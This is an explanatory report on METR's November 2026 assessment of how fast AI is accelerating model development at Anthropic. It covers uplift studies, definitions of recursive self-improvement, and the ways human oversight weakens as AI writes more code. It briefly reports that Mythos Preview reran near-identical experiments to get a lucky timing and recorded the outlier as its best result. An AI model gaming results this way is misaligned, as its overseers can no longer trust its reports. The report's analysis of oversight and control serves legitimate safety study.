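# METR's November 2026 findings on human control and early signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic

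## What it means for an AI to build its successor

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, reported on 5 November 2026 that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a new model at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" which implied that this could happen soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the increase to AI itself.

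How significant these statements are depends on which parts of model training count as the most important. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a large staff months of varied work, and AI can take over some of that work long before it can take over all of it.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building an AI into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea to try.

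The work begins with choosing research directions. A company has more ideas than chips to test them on, so somebody has to decide which problems to work on, which earlier results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers call this skill "taste", and in June Anthropic still considered people better at it than Claude. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and pursue a goal over many steps, could survey past experiments and suggest new ones. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 says that agents already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

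Researchers next run experiments, typically by training one small model with a change to the method and another without it, then comparing the two. The researcher states the question and what would count as success, and an agent can write the code, launch the runs, fix whatever breaks and tabulate the results. Anthropic says Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at this when the experiment is well specified. In one of the company's AI safety projects, agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports a similar account from an OpenAI employee, who said OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

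Pretraining is the long, expensive run in which the new model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Before it starts, people choose the model's size, the mix of data and the details of the method, based on what worked in small experiments. But a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and mistakes are expensive because a company can afford few such runs. During the run, someone watches for crashes and signs that the model isn't learning properly.

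An agent can do much of that monitoring. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days. Agents are not equally good at all such work, however. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

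The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how specialist firms create these tasks. A firm might hire an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts to build a simulated office with a data room and spreadsheets, set the assignment and define success. AI companies buy such environments by the thousand. An agent could interview the expert, draft variants of the task and grade the attempts. People would still have to decide which abilities the model should gain and whether a high score reflects those abilities, since a model can learn to score well without doing the job.

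The company evaluates the model before releasing it. Staff choose the benchmarks (standard sets of graded problems) and the tests for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and they interpret ambiguous results. Agents can write test cases, run them and read the transcripts far faster than any person. Anthropic already uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. This is convenient, but a judge from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots, so the choice of grader matters.

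Last, executives decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. An agent could assemble the evidence and recommend a decision, but the company would still be responsible for the consequences. A model can help build its successor before any customer has used it, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's own charts, for example, list its Mythos Preview model twice, once for the period of internal access and once for the released version.

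### Help, whole tasks, faster progress and a successor

People who say that AI is building AI may mean that it helps researchers, does whole tasks, speeds up overall progress, or builds a successor with little human intervention. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, a laboratory might want a better way to filter its training data.

A researcher there asks a chatbot for snippets of code, pastes them into an editor and runs everything by hand. She finishes sooner, so her uplift, the number of times more work she gets done with AI than without it, is above one. But AI has not completed a single task alone. A year later, she hands an agent the whole job of testing twenty filters overnight and reads the results in the morning. This is automation, which means AI does research work that people used to do. The laboratory's models still may not improve any faster if the winning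 filter then waits two months for time on the chips.

Suppose the laboratory clears that queue and puts agents to work everywhere else, until its models improve twice as fast as before. Progress has accelerated, but AI is not yet building its successor, because people still pick the directions and approve the recipe for each pretraining run. AI would be building its successor only if agents carried the work from the choice of ideas to the finished model, and people did little or nothing that the result depended on.

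Published figures on this are easy to misread. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that "leading" meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure measures automation and doesn't show how fast research is progressing. Neither does the June essay's statistic that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic itself says overstates the productivity gain.

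Speeding up one task speeds up overall progress by less, because the parts of the work that have not sped up limit the whole. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Making half of the work ten times faster, for example, makes the whole only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has seen this effect in its own work, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

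Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reasons in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from a doubling of overall progress and infers the uplift behind it. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that give the same result as extra training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to grow more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in pace. If the two had contributed equally until then, the multipliers would need to grow three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

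Finding compute multipliers takes experiment compute as well as researchers' labour, because ideas have to be tested. In a simple model that weights the two inputs equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold rise in discovery takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need about a tenfold uplift today. She calls the figure very uncertain, and a different weighting of labour and experiment compute would change it considerably, but it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report informally. If AI did cause the doubling, it has multiplied each researcher's labour by much more than two, though it need not have been able to do the work unaided.

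An AI could also build its successor without speeding up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the prediction that AI will soon fully automate AI research and development from the prediction that progress will then accelerate until it yields superintelligence. If a laboratory's AI designed and trained each new model alone but took as long as people once had, only the first prediction would be fulfilled.

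### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts this argument and credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the later term. The term may have first appeared in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper from around 2002, according to Heusser (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. On a narrow reading of "self", it describes a program that inspects and rewrites its own code.

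Anthropic's June essay uses "recursive self-improvement" to describe a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This is a demanding standard because the AI must do both the design and the development without people. Anthropic said that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions were ready for. Scientific American's report on the essay described the idea more loosely, as systems that build their successors "with little human input", which would allow a few people to stay involved. The AI Security Institute uses the strict version, in which the process needs no human intervention.

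In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined recursive self-improvement much more broadly, as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This definition makes it a matter of degree, so Amodei could describe it as the main driver of recent progress at Anthropic even though the company had not achieved it by its own June definition. OpenAI likewise wrote that it saw "early signs" of it in current systems, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) had even applied the term to models that keep learning after their training ends, a technique that does not involve a successor.

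Critics have objected to this loose usage. Heusser accuses AI companies of subtly changing the definition. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, and the question has some force, because a Claude model that helps train the next one does not alter itself. Instead, a company uses its chips and staff, along with the model, to improve its line of products. Still, the feedback Good described does not require a single self, only that each generation help build a better one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the product of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, frames the matter this way and leaves open how far the process could go.

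Pickering (2026) raises a more substantive objection in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*. Pickering grants that models generate training data, write code and rank outputs, but argues that this is still AI-assisted development because people select the objectives and validate the data from outside. This description of present practice agrees fairly well with METR's findings. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because the fact that people choose the objectives today does not show that they will always have to.

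By November 2026, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, had published a post on the terminology of recursive self-improvement and how to approach it, one of the pieces that Mowshowitz (2026) set out to cover in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ball's earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, had applied the term to AI companies whose research workforces grow within a year or two from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, mostly AI agents whose only job is to make themselves smarter. Mowshowitz thinks no single moment marks the start, but that it is useful to speak of a point at which the process has clearly begun, with people increasingly out of the loop and progress feeding on itself. Unlike Anthropic's June wording, this usage makes acceleration part of the definition.

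### Two senses of human control

"Human control" can mean that people direct the research and do its decisive parts themselves, or that they can oversee AI systems, understand what those systems are doing and stop them. METR's finding about autonomous contributions concerns the first sense. It does not establish whether anyone at Anthropic would notice, or could halt, a system that misbehaved.

How much of the research AI does is a separate question from how much control humans have over it. A researcher may choose every experiment and still miss a flaw in ten thousand lines of code that an agent wrote overnight. In principle, AI could also do all of the research in a laboratory whose staff could inspect each step and shut the whole thing down. In practice, giving AI more of the research tends to make human control harder. Anthropic's essay anticipates a time when Claude produces code faster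 than staff can review it. If they approved it anyway, they would still be making the decisions, but without knowing enough about what they were approving. The essay also warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The AI Security Institute adds that faster progress could outrun the work of measuring what new models can do and preparing safeguards.

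### METR

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It began as a team within another research organisation and became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists three lines of work: measuring capabilities, including how well AI can automate AI research; testing how well automated monitors catch AI systems behaving badly; and assessing risk. So METR studies human control in both senses, in separate projects. It has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

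Donations fund METR, and Chan and Huamani report that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors and calls the November report "commissioned by Anthropic". The Associated Press reports that Anthropic invited METR in, which is consistent with "commissioned" if the word doesn't imply a fee. METR depends on the companies mostly for access. It needed Anthropic's agreement to examine the company's internal data, and the terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied significantly on information readers could not see.

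## What was known before the investigation, 2025 to July 2026

Before August 2026, most of what outsiders knew about AI's contribution to research at Anthropic came from employees' estimates of how much more work they did with AI, and from counts of the code they produced. METR had reason to distrust such estimates because in 2025 it had timed programmers working with and without AI, and they thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

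### The 2025 trial and its successor

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

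METR found that programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119. The programmers had expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Outside experts also expected AI to save time. Machine learning researchers predicted 62 minutes and economists predicted 61.

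METR had the programmers define each job before the coin flip, so that only the time it took could vary. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several.

The result applies to a narrow setting. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they already knew a great deal that an AI model would have had to work out, and the projects had strict standards for new code. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The size of the effect is also quite uncertain, since the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the models of 2026. The gap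 of about 40 percentage points between the speedup people believed they had and the measured slowdown is still relevant, because it casts doubt on every later survey that asks people to estimate their own uplift.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. METR (2026) explained that more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some jobs. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out these tenfold savings made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any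 one job had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

The raw results pointed towards a speed-up. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR thought these figures were probably lower bounds on the speed-up, and after talking to participants it thought AI was likely speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. But it called its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

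METR therefore began changing the design. It considered shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and a version in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also have assigned each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks but discourage even more of them from joining. The difficulty is likely to grow as AI improves, because a controlled trial needs people willing to work without it.

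### What staff said about their own work

Questionnaires are much cheaper than trials, and a company can use them to study models that are not available to the public. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to distinguish AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value meant how much more useful work a person produces with it. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

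The two can differ because people choose different work once AI makes it quick to do. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the old pace. Measured by speed, the week's output is 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 times what it would have been. But if the website hardly matters, the academic's contribution has barely changed.

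Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have made them too low.

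Anthropic was asking its staff similar questions, and used the answers to decide whether a model had become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that reports the new model's test results), published in February 2026, reported a survey of 16 technical employees. Their estimates of their uplift ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as much work) and a mean of 152% (about two and a half times as much).

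The survey also asked whether, within three months and with better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work), the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five people in the latter two groups, some of whom had given inconsistent answers. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final count as zero out of 16.

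Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, came two months later. This time Anthropic asked 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't do so.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares these five people with the zero for Opus 4.6, which makes Mythos Preview look like a sharp break. Most of that contrast comes from the follow-up conversations. Before Anthropic contacted anyone, five of 16 people had given a favourable answer about Opus 4.6, nearly the same proportion as the five of 18 for Mythos Preview.

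The fourfold figure comes from a larger, separate poll. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's work on overestimation as one reason. The rise from twofold to fourfold in a month or two is also hard to interpret, because the February survey received only 16 answers and had deliberately included people who were not heavy users of Claude.

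In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, citing the need for compute to run experiments. It also gave examples of poor research by the model. After finishing one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a faster timing by chance, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. When employees said in the first weeks that the model had made a major discovery by itself, Anthropic looked into each case and found that the model had contributed less than claimed or had carried out a person's idea.

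Yet Anthropic's AI progress had sped up according to the AECI, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and is the company's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The AECI had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that they had received no significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to share, because the advances were secret. Outsiders therefore had to take Anthropic's explanation for the faster progress largely on trust.

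### How much a fourfold uplift would matter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected in April that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the system card didn't define "productivity uplift", quote the question people were asked or say how long they had spent answering it. The system card also left unclear whether Anthropic believed the number. The June essay supplied some of these details.

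The size of the gain from a "fourfold uplift" depends on how uplift is defined. Under the strictest definition, AI is as useful to the company as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times faster. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate and some work can't be split up. The gain could be smaller still if the term means only that employees would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, since they might never have chosen those tasks without it.

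Greenblatt considered a fourfold uplift in the demanding sense very unlikely. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55, and he believed well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question put the figure closer to 1.5 than to four. If he learned that the fourfold figure was right, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that matches people at AI research from about five years to two and a half.

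He also disputed the step from uplift to progress. In his model, the pace of research on better methods is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is the speed of the researchers and *C* is experiment compute. With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift makes this research about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes around two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, which AI's help with research doesn't directly speed up. Overall progress would then be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take an uplift of 5.3.

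Anthropic's estimate implied an uplift of about 40. The two numbers differ mainly because they assume different things about how far extra labour can make up for limited compute. Greenblatt regards exponents on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The uplift needed for a doubling is about 21 at 0.3 and 3.7 at 0.7, so even the highest figure is only about half of what Anthropic's estimate implied. Anthropic hadn't published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had found a good reason for a lower exponent or was discounting a survey it didn't fully trust.

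Greenblatt found another weakness in Anthropic's reasoning about what caused the recent speed-up. The system card had argued that, even if AI was the cause, the models responsible would be the older ones that helped build Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself. This is true but not reassuring, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should be expected to speed it up more.

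Todd interpreted the numbers similarly. He put the true uplift near 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2, and thought Mythos Preview's lead more likely came from chance or an unusually large training run. He also said that if the people in Anthropic's poll were right, an intelligence explosion could come much sooner.

### METR's review of the February risk report

By then Anthropic had already based a formal safety judgement on the smaller of its surveys. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The concern was that AI could advance a field such as weapons development, or AI itself, so quickly that it upset the balance of power between countries or outpaced the safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, the field the company knew best, and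 took this as a sign that the model couldn't automate research in other important fields either.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this conclusion, so it depended mostly on the 16 employees. Anthropic had decided that if a model scored above 0.6 on one set of research tasks, it could not rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

METR examined the reasoning between March and May, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The lowest answer employees could give about replacing a researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. All 16 people could have chosen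 the most sceptical answer while thinking the odds nearly even, which is far too high a probability to support "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people towards the sceptical answer. Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input for "ruling out" the next safety level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with the employees whose answers suggested a more capable model. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, so it treated this as a minor flaw. It was more concerned that employees might misjudge what better scaffolding could get out of a model they had hardly used, because programmers in its own trial had badly misjudged AI's effect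 on work they knew well.

Anthropic had also wrongly counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people it contacted never said that the model fell short. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the complaint from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The argument would have been flawed even with a better survey, because the question was too narrow. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace a researcher, and had treated a "no" as evidence that AI would not dangerously speed up research. METR replied that progress might still become fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic feared if agents did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

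METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR said it aimed to remove the general veto from later reviews.

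### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's next major piece of evidence came from its records rather than its employees' impressions. Its June essay, which Fortune (2026) called viral the day after it appeared, reported that code per engineer was about 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic did not try to estimate how much more research this represented.

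Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, tried to do so in July. He divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results, and asks how well more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about *σ*% more of it relative to the other. When *σ* is close to zero, extra code is useless without extra thinking to go with it. When *σ* is large, extra code can largely make up for a shortage of thinking.

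The standard formula for output with a constant elasticity is

*Y* = [*β* × *q*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × *r*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *q* is the amount of code and *r* the amount of other work, both relative to their levels before AI, and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa sets *β* at one half. He assumes that AI makes coding *g* times faster, does nothing for the other work, and leaves researchers free to divide their time as productively as possible. The uplift *U* and the rise in code output *M* are then

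*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Since *M* is eight, each choice of *σ* fixes both the speed of coding and the uplift.

If a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code, and *σ* is 0.5, so that code and other work depend heavily on each other, AI must make coding about 23 times faster for the researcher to produce eight times as much code. The researcher has no use for 23 times as much code, so cuts coding to about seven hours a week. That is roughly a third of the old time, and a third of 23 is about eight. The remaining 33 hours go to other work, which rises to 1.66 times its former level. At this elasticity, *Y* is the harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66, which is 2.75.

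If *σ* is 3, code can largely take the place of other work. The researcher then spends about 38 hours a week coding, nearly twice as long as before, and coding only has to be 4.2 times faster to produce the same eightfold rise. The uplift is 3.07.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Coding speed-up (*g*) | Share of time spent coding | Research uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
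| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The same amount of code is thus compatible with an enormous speed-up in coding that does comparatively little for research, and with a much smaller speed-up in which each additional line is worth more. The estimated research uplift is nearly the same in both cases, partly by mathematical coincidence. Changing *σ* has two opposite effects on the estimate, and for small changes around *σ* = 1 they cancel exactly when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, which is very close to the factor of eight used here.

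Kwa's result is much more sensitive to *β*, which he chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. When *σ* is 1, the uplift is 8^*β*, which is 2.83 if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, 2 if they spent a third, and 4 if they spent two thirds.

The model also treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than the code on which a large experiment depends, and when Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per job. With a middle value of 1.83, the real increase is about 4.4 times and the uplift is around two. Some of the new code may be nearly worthless. Kwa's colleagues used AI to build things like a chart of every dependency between a project's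 tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also write more code because coding has become more fun.

Kwa still thought an uplift above two was more likely than not, and settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, one of the leaders of the 2025 trial, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. With that smaller increase, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess from April. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the value of the code rather than the economics.

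Even Kwa's higher estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times faster, and if a third of progress comes from larger training runs, overall progress is only about 1.5 times faster. Kwa was not reassured, because compute was tripling every year, which by the same formula is enough on its own to make research about 1.6 times faster each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times faster, although AI's help alone would only double its pace.

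Anthropic had much of the information that could have narrowed these estimates. Records of how researchers divided their time would have helped determine *σ*, and a sample of the code would have shown how much of it was padding, but neither was public in July 2026.

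## The investigation of August to October 2026 and the pace it measured

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary published the day after METR's findings. That is a little more than half a year of one person's time.

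METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's more detailed list of what it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, the scores of unreleased Anthropic models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

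METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The investigation therefore doesn't establish whether the company's safety work kept pace with its models.

As usual, METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

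Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October, nine weeks after METR started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as "employee-like access" and connects it to the company's September commitment to stronger outside assessment and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would look at the private material and publish their conclusions, along with whatever evidence they could share.

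### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to hold back secrets that might help its competitors move faster. The reason could be commercial or about safety, since helping a competitor would reduce Anthropic's lead and also speed up an industry that the company's chief executive had asked in September to slow down.

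METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is improvement in a model that comes from better methods with the same amount of compute, so these estimates bear directly on whether research at Anthropic has sped up. Without the withheld evidence, readers can see that Anthropic's staff use AI heavily and that the finished models score better, but they can see little of what happened in between. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

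METR's earlier work on AI companies had lost much less to redaction. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so. On 20 October METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, and that it cut nothing. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the Risk Report, so they had learned less confidential information. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR's statement of the terms mentions no veto. Although these terms were better on paper, METR could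 publish a smaller share of what it knew, because it had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

METR's good record of honesty is one reason to believe it anyway. In May it had said publicly that Anthropic's evidence for a "very low" risk was inadequate. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece published the same day, questioned the company's view of its own models. METR does have some incentive to go easy on companies, since it needs them to let it in again. It acknowledged that it could lose future access by being willing to criticise redactions, but it still criticised them.

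An honest evaluator can still be wrong, and readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR itself said the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Another team with the same files might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the public argument is only the part it was allowed to make, and that the private case is stronger. That may be true, but evidence open to several readings doesn't necessarily strengthen a case. Mowshowitz also supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

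Six weeks before METR published its findings, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, described this problem in general terms in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor can confirm that a company's accounts follow agreed rules, but there are no agreed rules for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Until such rules exist, experts need to see the evidence to argue about how to interpret it.

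Despite the redactions, METR was able to publish its main measurement of pace and a chart, which outsiders have redrawn and compared with public data. The redactions leave outsiders with far less evidence for judging how much of the change AI caused.

### How the index turns test scores into a rate of progress

METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many tests of different difficulty into one long scale, which is useful because no single benchmark can track progress for long. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly, so the test distinguishes between models for only a few years, and sometimes only a few months.

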